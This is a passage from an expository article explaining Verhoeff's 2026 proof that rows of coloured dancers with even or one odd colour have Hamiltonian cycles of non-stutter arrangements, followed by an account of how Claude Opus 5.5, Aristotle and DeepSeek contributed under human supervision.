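In longer rows, a bridge might end at an arrangement that a lifted swap already uses. If the last domino is mixed, we can often avoid this by choosing the order of its two colours. A swap across dominoes never moves the last dancer of an even-length row, so both ends of a swap in the shorter row have the same last colour. We can therefore choose the order separately for each last colour. If one bridge enters the block at a front part ending in a given colour, we give the lifted swaps for that colour the opposite order.

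In signature (2,2,2), for example, the bridge 122100–122010 enters the block 01 at 122010, whose front part, 1220, ends in colour 0 and whose last domino is 10. We therefore append 01 to all swaps whose front parts end in 0, so 2210–2120 becomes 221001–212001.

The order doesn't help with a double, which looks the same either way round. It also doesn't help in the block ab, because the bridges from ad and bd both arrive at front parts ending in d, one with the last domino ba and the other with ab, so neither order is safe. In both cases, we choose a front part that is free in the shorter row, so no lifted swap can use it.

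Signature (2,2,2) has examples of both. Without the last domino, the block 00 has two dancers in each of the colours 1 and 2, with the swaps 1122–1212 and 2211–2121. Its bridge needs a front part ending in 1. There are three of these, 2211, 2121 and 1221, and only 1221 is free. This is how we get the bridge 122100–122010. The bridges from the blocks 02 and 12 need a free arrangement of 0, 1, 2 and 2 that ends in 2. With 2102 they are

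210120–210210 and 210021–210201.

We therefore have to prove by induction something stronger than the lemma, namely that for every colour in the row some free arrangement ends in that colour. We must find such arrangements in the longer row too. If a colour z has at least three dancers, we take a free front part ending in z and append zz. The bridge from the block zz starts at a front part ending in another colour, so the new arrangement is free. If z is neither a nor b, we can take a free front part ending in b and append az. The only bridge that meets this block at a front part ending in b has the order za, so this arrangement is also free. The remaining cases, in which z is a or b and has at most two dancers, are similar.

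For (2,2,2), this gives 15 lifted swaps and five bridges, which connect all 21 hypercubes. Each stutter is a single point, so it can belong to only one of these swaps.

### Families and rung stitches

Suppose every colour has an even number of dancers. We put two non-stutters in the same family if their rightmost mixed dominoes have the same two colours and are followed by the same doubles. For example, the arrangement 01331022 belongs to the family …|01|22. Flipping a domino doesn't change these colours or doubles, so each hypercube lies within one family.

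The dancers to the left of the rightmost mixed domino form the front part, and they can stand in any order. Every colour still has an even number of dancers after we set aside the doubles on the right. When we also set aside the mixed domino, two colours become odd, so the front part has no stutters. We apply Lemma 18 to the front part and turn each swap into a stitch by flipping the rightmost mixed domino, as we did for (3,1). Verhoeff calls these rung stitches. They join all the hypercubes of the family in a tree, and no two of them use the same rung. We can make all these gluings at once because a boustrophedon cycle contains every rung of its hypercube.

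For (2,2,2), the front part of the family …|01 consists of dancers in colours 0, 1, 2 and 2. The three swaps found above for these dancers give three rung stitches, which join two squares and two cubes. With a suitable choice of cycles in the cubes, the result is

220101 → 221001 → 212001 → 122001 → 122010 → 120210 → 102210 → 012210 → 012201 → 102201 → 120201 → 210201 → 210210 → 212010 → 221010 → 220110 → 202110 → 022110 → 022101 → 021201 → 021210 → 201210 → 201201 → 202101 → 220101.

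The six families for signature (2,2,2) contain exactly the same arrangements as Verhoeff's six cycles of 2017. For (2,2,2,2) there are 30 families and 30 cycles. The difficulty in 2017 was proving that particular links lay on Verhoeff's cycles. We build the new cycles from hypercube cycles that we choose, so we can make sure they contain the links needed to join the families.

### Descent stitches

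If a family has doubles to the right of its mixed domino, a descent stitch joins it to a family with one fewer double. The stitch swaps a dancer in the mixed domino with a neighbour in the first of these doubles.

Suppose the mixed domino holds colours a and b, and the first double on its right is yy. Let e be the higher-numbered of a and b, except that if one of them is y, e is the other one. Call the remaining colour of the pair e′. The swap is

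… | ab | e′e | yy | … → … | ab | e′y | ey | …

The dots stand only for doubles. Such a row exists because, once we set aside the doubles on the right, a and b still have at least two dancers each, and the other dancers can form doubles. The swap splits yy, so the rightmost mixed domino is now one place further right. Flipping ab before and after the swap completes the stitch. Since ab is not the rightmost mixed domino in either hypercube, the stitch uses no rungs.

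### The whole construction for (4,2)

Signature (4,2) needs one stitch of each of these kinds. It has 12 non-stutters in three squares:

| Skeleton | Family | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 00\|01\|01 | …\|01 | 000101 – 001001 – 001010 – 000110 – 000101 |
| 01\|00\|01 | …\|01 | 010001 – 100001 – 100010 – 010010 – 010001 |
| 01\|01\|00 | …\|01\|00 | 010100 – 100100 – 101000 – 011000 – 010100 |

The first two squares belong to the same family. Its front part has signature (3,1), and the swap 0010–0100 gives the rung stitch we have already seen.

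The third square is a family of its own. In the rule for descent stitches, y is 0, so e is 1 and e′ is 0. The swap therefore leads from 01|01|00 to 01|00|10, and the stitch is

010100 → 100100 → 100010 → 010010 → 010100.

The two gluings exchange the following links.

| Stitch | Links removed | Links added |
|---|---|---|
| Rung | 001001–001010 and 010001–010010 | 001001–010001 and 001010–010010 |
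| Descent | 010100–100100 and 010010–100010 | 010100–010010 and 100100–100010 |

The arrangement 010010 appears in both stitches. This does no harm, because they remove different links there. It loses both of its links inside the middle square, and the new cycle passes through it from the first square to the third:

001001 → 000101 → 000110 → 001010 → 010010 → 010100 → 011000 → 101000 → 100100 → 100010 → 100001 → 010001 → 001001.

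Verhoeff's 2017 induction produced the same cycle, which is the only one possible. Five of the 12 non-stutters have only two links to other non-stutters, so any Hamiltonian cycle must use those links, eight in all. It cannot use 001001–001010 or 010100–100100, because each would close a loop of four with three of those eight. This forces the remaining four links, which are the ones that the two gluings add.

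The stutters are 000011, 001100 and 110000. We can reach them by detours from 000101, 001010 and 101000:

001001 → 000101 → 000011 → 000101 → 000110 → 001010 → 001100 → 001010 → 010010 → 010100 → 011000 → 101000 → 110000 → 101000 → 100100 → 100010 → 100001 → 010001 → 001001.

This closed Lehmer walk has 18 steps, 12 for the cycle and two for each detour.

### Root stitches

Descent stitches lead from any family to one with no doubles on the right, in which the last domino of the row is mixed. With two colours, there is only one such family, …|01, so the rung and descent stitches already connect everything. (At this point Verhoeff's paper says that with two colours the rung stitches alone form the tree. That is a slip, since rung stitches never leave a family and (4,2) needs its descent stitch. The proof isn't affected.)

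With three or more colours, several families have no doubles on the right, and root stitches connect them to …|01. Take the family …|ab, where a is lower than b and the two are not 0 and 1. Let c be the lowest-numbered colour other than a and b. The root stitch uses the swap

ab | … | cc | ba → ab | … | cb | ca,

where the dots again stand for doubles, and it flips the first domino of the row. It leads to …|01 if a is 0, and to …|0a otherwise. In the second case, one more root stitch leads to …|01 unless we are already there. With four colours, for instance, …|23 is joined to …|02, which is joined to …|01.

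Signature (2,2,2) needs three descent stitches and two root stitches. Each combines the swap in the table with a flip of the first domino.

| Kind | From family | To family | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | …\|12\|00 | …\|02 | 121200 → 121020 |
| Descent | …\|02\|11 | …\|12 | 020211 → 020121 |
| Descent | …\|01\|22 | …\|12 | 010122 → 010212 |
| Root | …\|02 | …\|01 | 021120 → 021210 |
| Root | …\|12 | …\|01 | 120021 → 120201 |

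The two root stitches need the links 021210–201210 and 120201–210201 in the family …|01. Both are on the cycle of 24 given above, which is why we chose the cycles in its cubes that way. Besides these five stitches, each of the three families without doubles on the right has three rung stitches. The total is 14, the number needed for a tree of 15 hypercubes, and the gluings produce a cycle of all 84 non-stutters.

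For (2,2,2,2), the tree consists of 228 rung stitches within the 30 families and 29 descent and root stitches between them.

### Why the stitches never get in each other's way

Descent and root stitches use links that are not rungs, and the statement about boustrophedon cycles guarantees only one such link per hypercube. So we must show that no hypercube meets two of these stitches.

To prove this, Verhoeff compares the rightmost mixed domino with the domino immediately to its left. We can read both from the skeleton.

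| Hypercube | Domino on the left | Rightmost mixed domino | Colours in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a descent stitch | ab | ab | both |
| Start of a root stitch | cc | ab | none |
| End of a descent stitch | e′y | ey | only y |
| End of a root stitch | bc | ac | only c |

A descent stitch and a root stitch can't have the same start, and neither can start where a stitch of either kind ends, because the dominoes have different numbers of colours in common. Two stitches of the same kind also have different starts, because only one stitch leads out of each family.

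At the end of a descent stitch, the colour common to both dominoes is y. The other colour of the rightmost domino is e, and the other colour of the domino on the left is e′, or y again if that domino is a double. Together with the remaining doubles on the right, these colours determine the family the stitch came from, so two descent stitches can't end in the same hypercube. For root stitches, we can read off a, b and c in the same way.

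A descent stitch and a root stitch never end in the same hypercube. If they did, the common colour would be c, and the descent stitch would come from the family …|ab|cc. The hypercube's rightmost mixed domino would contain e because the descent stitch ends there, and a because the root stitch ends there, so e would be a. But c is neither a nor b, so e is the higher-numbered of a and b, which is b.

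This is the only reason for choosing the higher-numbered colour as e. If we made the opposite choice for the family …|12|00 in signature (2,2,2), the descent stitch would lead from 122100 to 122010, in the cube 12|02|01, where the root stitch from …|12 also ends. The two stitches would need the links 122010–212010 and 120201–210201, and no Hamiltonian cycle of the cube contains both links and all four rungs.

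With at most one such stitch at each hypercube, we can choose all the cycles. If a descent or root stitch meets the hypercube, we take a boustrophedon cycle that contains the link it uses. Otherwise, any boustrophedon cycle will do. No two stitches use the same link, since the rung stitches use different rungs and the other stitches use no rungs. Gluing along the tree then proves the theorem:

If a row has at least two colours and every colour has an even number of dancers, its non-stutter graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

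With the stutters added as detours, every such row has a closed Lehmer walk with the fewest possible detours.

The proof requires no search, no separate check of small signatures, and no earlier theorem about Hamiltonian paths or cycles in neighbour-swap graphs. It needs no separate argument for the two-colour rows that Verhoeff settled in 2017. The only induction on the length of the row is in Lemma 18, and it deals with single swaps, not cycles. We can make every choice by a fixed rule, such as taking the first free arrangement in dictionary order, so the proof is also a procedure for writing out the cycle.

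We need another fact about this construction to handle rows with one odd colour. Descent and root stitches meet only hypercubes with two or three mixed dominoes, because all the other dominoes in their definitions are doubles. A hypercube of dimension four or more is therefore glued to others only along rungs. We can replace its cycle with a boustrophedon cycle that contains any other link we choose, and all the gluings still work.

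## Rows with exactly one odd colour, and the complete theorem

When one colour is odd, some hypercubes contain only two arrangements, too few to form a cycle. In signature (4,2,3), for example, 000211220 and 002011220 form a hypercube of dimension one. For these rows, Verhoeff therefore removes the last entry and uses the theorems about the shorter rows, instead of gluing hypercubes directly. Verhoeff's 2017 proof began the same way but left the cycles separate. The 2026 proof joins them, although we know nothing about most of them except that they exist.

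### Sorting by the last dancer

Let x be the odd colour. We again sort the non-stutters into blocks by the colour of the last dancer.

In the block ending in x, each row without its last dancer has only even colours. The theorem for such rows gives a single cycle through the non-stutters, called the all-even cycle. In a block ending in any other colour z, each row without its last dancer has exactly two odd colours, so the block contains no stutters. If the full row has at least three colours, Stachowiak's theorem gives each of these other blocks a cycle, except in signature (2j,2,1), which needs a separate construction.

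In signature (4,2,3), four dancers wear 0, two wear 1 and three wear 2, so the odd colour is 2.

| Last dancer | Signature of the other eight | Non-stutters in the block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4,2,2) | 408 |
| 0 | (3,2,3) | 560 |
| 1 | (4,1,3) | 280 |

Together the blocks contain 1,248 non-stutters. The 12 stutters all end in 2.

Only a swap of the last two dancers leads from one block to another. Take a link in the block ending in 0 whose two arrangements both have a 2 in the second-last place. Swapping the last two dancers in both arrangements gives a parallel link in the block ending in 2. Verhoeff calls this link the partner of the first. If the cycle of the first block contains the link and the cycle of the second contains its partner, we can glue the two cycles.

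Stachowiak's theorem gives a cycle through the 560 arrangements ending in 0 but doesn't identify any of the cycle's links. We could track particular links through every stage of Stachowiak's construction, but this kind of tracking made the 2017 cycles so hard to join.

We must also be able to put the partner on the all-even cycle. If the partner flips a domino, it lies inside a hypercube, and we may be able to choose a cycle of that hypercube that contains it. If it is a swap across two dominoes, it joins two hypercubes, and it is on the all-even cycle only if one of the gluings added it. We therefore need an arrangement in the block ending in 0 at which every possible cycle uses a link whose partner is a flip.

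### Links that every cycle must use

The arrangement 01100220 has signature (4,2,2). Its first and last dancers wear the same colour, and the dancers between them form the doubles 11, 00 and 22. Verhoeff calls such an arrangement a shifted stutter, because moving the dominoes one place to the right would make them all doubles. In their usual places, the dominoes are 01|10|02|20. The colour never changes between one domino and the next, so all four links are flips.

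We insert a dancer in the odd colour, 2, just before the last dancer and get 011002220. This arrangement is in the block ending in 0 and has three links inside that block.

| Link in the block ending in 0 | Partner, without its final 2 | Domino that flips |
|---|---|---|
| 011002220–101002220 | 01100220–10100220 | first |
| 011002220–010102220 | 01100220–01010220 | second |
| 011002220–011020220 | 01100220–01102020 | third |

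A Hamiltonian cycle of the block passes through 011002220 and uses two of these three links. We don't know which two, but either works, because all three have a flip as their partner.

For the block ending in 1, we can use the shifted stutter 10022001. Inserting a 2 before the last dancer gives 100220021, which has four links inside the block. Three have flips as partners. The fourth, which Verhoeff calls the exit, swaps the seventh and eighth dancers and leads to 100220201. It has no partner because it moves the dancer in the second-last place, who also moves in the swap between blocks. But a cycle uses two links at 100220021, so at least one of them has a partner.

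The same argument works for any shifted stutter that begins and ends with z, provided its last double has a different colour. If its hypercube has dimension r, the shifted stutter has r links, one for each mixed domino. After we insert the dancer in colour x, the first r − 1 of these correspond to links in the block ending in z. There is also an exit if the last double isn't in colour x. Any cycle of the block therefore uses at least one link whose partner is a flip.

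Stachowiak's gluings also rely on arrangements with few links, but those arrangements have only two each, so the cycle must use both. At a shifted stutter, we may have to check which links the cycle uses before adapting the all-even cycle to it.

### Rerouting the all-even cycle

Suppose the cycle of the block ending in 0 uses the link 011002220–101002220. The all-even cycle must then contain its partner, 01100220–10100220.

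This partner lies in the hypercube 01|01|02|02, which has dimension four. In the all-even construction, descent and root stitches meet only hypercubes with two or three mixed dominoes, so all the stitches at this hypercube are rung stitches. They need the eight rungs, which flip the last domino. The partner flips the first domino, so we can request it as the extra link of a boustrophedon cycle:

01100202 → 01100220 → 10100220 → 10100202 → 10010202 → 10010220 → 01010220 → 01010202 → 01012002 → 01012020 → 10012020 → 10012002 → 10102002 → 10102020 → 01102020 → 01102002 → 01100202.

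The odd-numbered steps of this cycle are rungs, and the second step is the requested link. If we put the cycle in the hypercube before gluing, all the planned stitches still work. They remove only rungs from this cycle, so the requested link remains on the finished all-even cycle.

With a 2 added at the end, that cycle contains 011002202–101002202. We can now remove this link and 011002220–101002220, and add

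011002220–011002202 and 101002220–101002202.

This joins the block ending in 0 to the block ending in 2. We join the block ending in 1 in the same way, at its own shifted stutter, 10022001. We need no further gluings, because every block other than the one ending in the odd colour is attached directly to the all-even cycle. We must know the cycles of the other blocks before we choose the all-even cycle.

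The cycle that Verhoeff built for (4,2,3) goes through all 560 non-stutters ending in 0, then 236 ending in 2, all 280 ending in 1, and the remaining 172 ending in 2. Adding the 12 detours gives the 1,272-step walk that Verhoeff drew as a braid.

Stachowiak's construction supplies the cycles for the blocks with two odd colours, but the gluing would work unchanged with cycles from any other source, such as a faster program or a computer search.

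### Why dimension four and three colours matter

A boustrophedon cycle can guarantee only one extra link, and in a square or a cube, a descent or root stitch may already need it. We therefore look for shifted stutters in hypercubes of dimension four or more.

We can control the dimension by choosing the order of the doubles. We list the colour of the first dancer, then the colour of each double, and read the list in a circle. Each neighbouring pair in the circle is the contents of one domino, so the dimension is the number of colour changes. For 01100220 the circle is 0, 1, 0, 2, with four changes. If we reorder the doubles as 00, 11, 22, we get 00011220, or 00|01|12|20, which has three mixed dominoes.

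A circle with four or more colours always has at least four changes. For example, we can use 01122330 for signature (2,2,2,3). With three colours, one must appear in two separate parts of the circle. If colour z has at least four dancers, we put its remaining doubles between the doubles of the other two colours, as in 01100220. If only two dancers wear z, another colour with at least four dancers can stand on both sides of the third colour, as in 10022001. This works unless the row without the odd dancer has signature (2,2,2).

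The number of colours matters because each block other than the one ending in x needs its own extra link on the all-even cycle. If two of these links were in the same hypercube, we might not be able to include both. Verhoeff rules this out by proving that a hypercube contains at most one arrangement with three or more colours and no links across dominoes.

Suppose another arrangement with the same skeleton as 01|10|02|20 has no links across dominoes. If it begins with 0, the second dancer wears 1. The third must also wear 1, because otherwise there would be a link across the first two dominoes. The fourth then wears 0, and continuing to the right gives 01|10|02|20 again.

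If the row begins with 1, the second, third and fourth dancers wear 0, 0 and 1. The fifth would then have to wear 1, but the third domino contains only 0 and 2. In general, starting with the other colour works only if every domino contains the same two colours, so it fails when the row has a third colour.

Two colours can cause a collision. The arrangements 01100110 and 10011001 are shifted stutters for colours 0 and 1, and both lie in the hypercube 01|01|01|01.

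Removing the odd dancer leaves two colours only if the signature is (2p,2q,1). Suppose first that p and q are both at least two, as in (4,4,1). We avoid the collision by keeping dancers of the same colour together as far as possible. For the block ending in 0, we use 00011110. It has only two links, to 00101110 and 00011101. Neither of these is a stutter, so every Hamiltonian cycle of the non-stutters of (4,4) contains both links.

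Inserting the single dancer gives 000111120, which also has two links inside its block, so the block's cycle must use both. One is the exit, and the other leads to 001011120. The partner of the second link is 00011110–00101110, which we already know is on the all-even cycle. The same argument with 0 and 1 exchanged attaches the other block, so neither gluing requires changing the all-even cycle.

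### The rows that use an explicit cycle for (2,2,2)

Removing a dancer of the odd colour from signature (3,2,2) or (2,2,2,1) leaves (2,2,2). Every shifted stutter of that row lies in a cube, where a descent or root stitch can interfere.

This can happen in signature (2,2,2,1), for example, where colour 3 has the single dancer. Suppose we choose the shifted stutter 200112 for the block ending in 2. Its cube, 02|01|12, already contains the end of the descent stitch from the family …|02|11, which needs the link 020121–200121. The only cycle of the cube that contains this link and all four rungs does not contain 200112–020112. The unknown cycle in the block ending in 2 passes through 2001132. If it uses the exit there and the link to 0201132, the only available partner is the missing link 200112–020112.

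Verhoeff deals with both signatures by replacing the general all-even cycle with an explicit one. It is the cycle of 84 arrangements in the dance for six dancers. We can write it down as a series of 28 swaps, which the dancers make three times, starting from 001212. The digit 1 means that the first dancer from the left trades places with the second, 2 that the second trades with the third, and so on:

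35321 54131 41312 15251 52313 232.

The first round leads to 112020, which is the starting arrangement with its colours renamed. The 28 arrangements of one round include exactly one from each set of three that differ only by this renaming, so the cycle visits every non-stutter once.

On the explicit cycle, the neighbours of the shifted stutter 011220 are 101220, the flip of its first domino, and 012120, the flip of its second. After the changes of colour, the same is true of 122001 and 200112. In a cube, these two flips are the only partners that a block can require, so the explicit cycle already contains whichever one the unknown cycle needs.

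For (2,2,2,1), three gluings join the 84 non-stutters ending in the single colour to three blocks of 180 arrangements, giving a cycle of length 624. For (3,2,2), two gluings join the 84 non-stutters ending in the colour used three times to two blocks of 60, giving a cycle of length 204.

### A grid for (2j,2,1)

In signature (2j,2,1), one block consists of the arrangements whose last dancer wears the colour with two dancers. Removing that dancer leaves signature (2j,1,1). This block has a Hamiltonian path but no Hamiltonian cycle. The 2026 proof gives a complete construction for the (2j,2,1) family, which we can follow for (4,2,1).

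With four dancers in 0, two in 1 and one in 2, there are 102 non-stutters. The block ending in 2 has 12, the block ending in 0 has 60, and the block ending in 1 has 30. The first two blocks have Hamiltonian cycles. Removing the last dancer from each arrangement in the third block leaves signature (4,1,1), so we need another way to include that block.

We can draw the 30 arrangements of (4,1,1) on a board with six rows and six columns. Dancer 2's position in the line-up gives the row, and dancer 1's gives the column. The diagonal stays empty because two dancers can't stand in the same place. When one of these dancers swaps with a 0, we move to a neighbouring square. When they swap with each other, we cross the diagonal to the mirror-image square. The board is therefore two triangular grids joined by five crossings.

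The triangle in which 1 stands before 2 has three more even arrangements than odd ones, so a cycle would need six crossings, but there are only five. Verhoeff leaves out the two arrangements joined by one of these crossings, 000120 and 000210. Since 000120 is even, the surplus in its triangle drops to two. A cycle through the remaining arrangements needs four crossings, and four are left.

Such a cycle exists:

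210000 → 201000 → 200100 → 200010 → 200001 → 020001 → 020010 → 020100 → 021000 → 012000 → 010200 → 010020 → 001020 → 001200 → 002100 → 002010 → 002001 → 000201 → 000021 → 000012 → 000102 → 001002 → 010002 → 100002 → 100020 → 100200 → 102000 → 120000 → 210000.

On the board, the cycle goes through the first nine arrangements by running out along one row and back along the next. For larger j, it makes more of these turns. It goes out and back along rows 0 and 1, then rows 2 and 3, and so on in one triangle, and along columns 1 and 2, then columns 3 and 4, and so on in the other. This staggering keeps the route a single cycle, because using the same pairs in both triangles would break it into several small ones.

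Three gluings now connect everything to the cycle of the block ending in 0.

| Link in the block ending in 0 | Partner | What it attaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0001120–0010120 | 0001102–0010102 | the 12 non-stutters ending in 2 |
| 2000110–2001010 | 2000101–2001001 | the cycle of 28 ending in 1 |
| 0002110–0001210 | 0002101–0001201 | the two arrangements left out |

Stachowiak's theorem again gives the cycle of the block ending in 0, so we must show that this cycle contains all the links in the left-hand column. The arrangements at the start of these links, without their final 0, are 000112, 200011 and 000211. Each has only two links in its graph, so a Hamiltonian cycle has to use both.

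The partners are also on the cycles we need. In signature (4,2), 000110 has only two links, so any cycle through the non-stutters uses the one to 001010. The cycle of 28 contains 200100–200010, which becomes the second partner when we add a 1 at the end. The last gluing inserts the missing pair by replacing a single step with three:

0002110 → 0002101 → 0001201 → 0001210.

For every larger j, the same three gluings work with two more 0s each time.

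The construction starts at j = 2. In signature (2,2,1), the blocks ending in 0 and in 1 both lack a cycle, so there is nothing to which we can attach the other pieces. For this signature Verhoeff gives an explicit cycle of 28 non-stutters. It starts at 00121 and, with the digits again standing for swaps, continues as follows:

24313 43124 12312 32131 24123 123.

The last swap leads back to 00121. The stutters of (2,2,1) are 00112, which is one swap from 00121, and 11002, which is one swap from 11020. Adding a detour to each stutter and back gives a closed Lehmer walk of 32 steps. This completes the proof that the non-stutter graph has a Hamiltonian cycle whenever there are at least three colours and exactly one of them is odd.

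### The complete theorem

Verhoeff's main theorem is the reformulated conjecture of 2017. Its proof combines three results, according to the number of odd colours:

- If no colour is odd, the all-even construction gives a cycle through the non-stutters.
- If exactly one colour is odd and there are at least three colours, we join the blocks as above.
- If two or more colours are odd, there are no stutters, and Stachowiak's theorem gives a cycle through all the arrangements, apart from the exceptions.

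The exceptions are the two-colour rows with at least one odd colour and the rows (2k,1,1). Their non-stutter graphs have paths but no cycles.

For a row with exactly one odd colour, the proof removes one dancer and then uses the theorems for rows with no odd colours and rows with two. Neither theorem depends on the result for one odd colour, so the argument isn't circular. The proof also avoids the induction back and forth between different kinds of row that Verhoeff's 2017 proof for two colours needed.

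The 2026 proof needs only one earlier result for its cycles, Stachowiak's theorem. Lehmer's conjecture covers the exceptional rows as well, so we also need their paths, which come from the earlier proofs for two colours and for (2k,1,1). Adding the stutters as detours then gives a Lehmer walk for every signature with at least two colours. A row with only one colour has a single arrangement and needs no swaps.

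The exceptions to the main theorem are exact for the non-stutter graph, but other tips can sometimes give a closed Lehmer walk where the stutters can't. In signature (3,2), for example, if we use 00011 and 11000 as the tips instead of the stutters 00110 and 11000, the dancers can return to their starting point:

00101 → 00011 → 00101 → 01001 → 10001 → 10010 → 10100 → 11000 → 10100 → 01100 → 01010 → 00110 → 00101.

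This closed walk has two detours, the fewest possible for (3,2). The table below therefore gives the kind of walk we get when the stutters are the tips. Where the last column lists an open walk, there may still be a closed one with other tips.

| Signature | All arrangements without detours | Lehmer walk with the stutters as tips |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | A single arrangement | No steps needed |
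| (even,1) | A path, but no cycle | No detours needed |
| Two colours, both odd | A path, but no cycle | No detours needed |
| (2k,1,1) | A path, but no cycle | No detours needed |
| Three or more colours, at least two odd, except (2k,1,1) | A cycle | No detours needed |
| Two colours, exactly one odd, except (even,1) | Neither a path nor a cycle | An open walk |
| Two colours, both even | Neither a path nor a cycle | A closed walk |
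| Three or more colours, at most one odd | Neither a path nor a cycle | A closed walk |

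## How the proof was found, and what people and AI systems each did

The proof in the preceding sections is the second that Verhoeff obtained in 2026. The first came from about six months of work with a series of AI models, and Verhoeff never published it. Claude Opus 5.5 found the second in late September, within hours of receiving the question.

### From a challenge in spring to a proof in September

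Verhoeff returned to Lehmer's problem because of a challenge from Anton Bakker, who said, "Software is done, and I bet mathematics as well." The 2026 paper thanks Bakker for the challenge. Verhoeff did not believe him. Two years earlier, AI had seemed to Verhoeff like a child at research-level mathematics. But Verhoeff then had a surprisingly mature discussion with Claude Opus 4.7, a new model from Anthropic at the time, and pursued the problem.

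Over the next months Verhoeff worked with the Claude models Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic was releasing new models quickly. Opus 5, for example, came out on 24 July (Willison 2026, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*). Progress was slow, but after about six months there was a complete proof and a version that a computer could check.

Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5.5, in an announcement dated 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Bakker asked the model for a simple proof from scratch, and it produced one within a couple of hours. Verhoeff's paper is dated 30 September, so it was finished at most eight days after the model's release.

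Eindhoven University of Technology announced the result on 8 October in a press release, which Baijens (2026) links to in *AI in de wiskunde*. The release's headline describes AI growing from an assistant into a grandmaster. IO+ retold the release the next day, replacing the word "assistant" with "servant".

### The long proof

The project first planned to merge separate cycles, like those Verhoeff had found in 2017, across the boundaries between the parts. This required the existing cycles to have links in the right places. Later, the project sorted the arrangements by their final colours and decided which links the gluings would use before looking for cycles that contained those links.

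Prescribing the links makes each gluing easy but the cycles harder to construct. We must then prove that each block has a Hamiltonian cycle through one or more particular links. If we build that cycle by splitting the block into smaller ones, the smaller blocks' cycles must also contain prescribed links, both for gluing those blocks together and for later gluings. The right choice of links can depend on the number of colours, which colours have an odd number of dancers, and whether a colour has only one or two.

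Such requirements are hardest to meet in short rows. The non-stutter graph of signature (4,2) has 16 links and only one Hamiltonian cycle, which uses 12 of them. If a general rule requires the cycle to use one of the other four, such as 010100–100100, it fails for this signature even if it works for every longer row. We then have to change the rule or treat the short row separately, and adapt every construction that builds on it.

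One way to treat a short row separately is to write out a suitable cycle, called a finite certificate, and check it step by step. Verhoeff reports that the long proof needed several sizeable certificates and a large case analysis.

Hypercubes remove nearly all of this work, because the proof never requires more links in a hypercube than a boustrophedon cycle can guarantee. Rows with one odd colour still need a split by the last dancer, but only one, and the proof prescribes no links in the cycles that come from Stachowiak's theorem. The only finite certificates left are the explicit cycles of 28 and 84 arrangements, which a patient reader can check by hand. The new proof takes fewer than 30 pages.

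Verhoeff says the main methodological lesson of the project is this contrast between months of case analysis and one idea about how to represent the rows.

### The search in September

The September brief differed from the earlier ones in its instructions to the model, which were to find a short and elegant proof, study the patterns in what had failed, and survey representations of the problem that nobody had tried.

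Opus 5.5 proposed reading a row as a sequence of dominoes, which led it to the hypercubes. It then tried the idea on small rows in which every colour appears an even number of times. Gluing together the Gray-code cycles of the hypercubes gave Hamiltonian cycles for these rows before any general proof existed.

The model developed this lead into the theorems for no odd colour and for one odd colour. It worked in several rounds, with multiple agents (instances of the model) doing different tasks, including writing the proof, independently recomputing every construction, looking for flaws in the argument, and refereeing it by hand.

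Verhoeff lists four new results: the tree of swaps that share no arrangement, the proof for even colours that follows from it, the use of shifted stutters to attach cycles about which we know nothing, and the way the proof uses Stachowiak's theorem without finite certificates. The list omits the hypercubes because group theorists already knew them.

### The division of labour

Verhoeff credits Opus 5.5 with both central ideas and with developing and auditing the proof. The article restates that proof in its own notation.

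Two other AI systems worked on the project. Aristotle, made by Harmonic, translated the hypercube proof and Stachowiak's construction into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, connected Aristotle's two packages, wrote separate programs to test the constructions on small rows, and prepared the article. It ran on Spike-1, the university's supercomputer. Verhoeff told IO+ that this computing power made it possible to move quickly enough from AI output to human checking and then to the next question.

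Verhoeff set the direction, supervised every session, made all the mathematical and editorial decisions, and takes responsibility for the contents. Verhoeff is the only author named on the title page. Bakker spent little time on the project but posed the challenge that restarted it and made the request that led to the short proof.

The proof also depends on older human work, above all Stachowiak's theorem of 1992 and Verhoeff's reformulation of 2017.

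### Differences between the accounts

The paper and the press coverage disagree on several details.

| | Verhoeff | IO+ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the first proof | Almost 200 pages | About 150 pages |
| Who put the question to Opus 5.5 | Bakker | Verhoeff |
| What the model produced within hours | A simple proof | Two core ideas |
| When Opus 4.7 enters the story | March | May |
| Duration of the work with AI | About half a year | The past year |

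The paper is the better source on who asked the question, because Verhoeff wrote it and thanks Bakker for asking. Baijens also names Verhoeff, but that article retells the same press release, so it isn't independent evidence. The page counts may refer to different drafts, but by either count the first proof was at least five times as long as the second.

Opus 4.7 was released on 16 April, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) appeared the same day. Verhoeff's remark about May fits this date, because he was describing what the model could do by then. But the paper places Bakker's challenge in March "when Opus 4.7 appeared", so either the month or the model is slightly off. March fits the six months of work better.

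The date matters because Verhoeff had also asked for a proof from scratch in March and got nothing useful. If the month is right, that attempt used a model older than Opus 4.7.

What Opus 5.5 knew at the start is harder to establish. Verhoeff told IO+ that the model did not receive the long proof, only the challenge to solve the problem from scratch. But the brief asked it to study failure patterns, so it needed some failures to study. These may have come from notes on the project's dead ends or from the model's own unsuccessful first attempts. Notes would have been a real help, even without a usable argument, because six months of dead ends would have shown the model which approaches to avoid. To find out which it had, we would need the prompt and a list of the files the model could open.

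### How far the model worked alone

In the original Dutch of IO+'s *Hoe deze wiskundige AI zag uitgroeien van knecht tot grootmeester* (2026), Verhoeff calls the short proof "autonoom geleverd" (delivered autonomously), whereas the long one came about in close collaboration. This doesn't fit easily with the paper's statement that Verhoeff made all the mathematical decisions. Both can be true if the model found the ideas and the argument by itself, while people decided what to ask, accept and publish.

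Verhoeff's testimony deserves weight because he credits somebody else with the decisive step on a problem he had studied for many years, and because he had watched several models work on it.

Verhoeff judged that advanced models could not do serious mathematics in December 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still made very basic mistakes. By May 2026, Opus 4.7 could serve as an advanced assistant, and in September Opus 5.5 solved the problem autonomously. This is one mathematician's experience with a few models, and a standard test would give a different order. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI lists scores of 32% for Opus 4.7 and 59% for an OpenAI model released six weeks earlier. The best score on that tier has since reached 100%.

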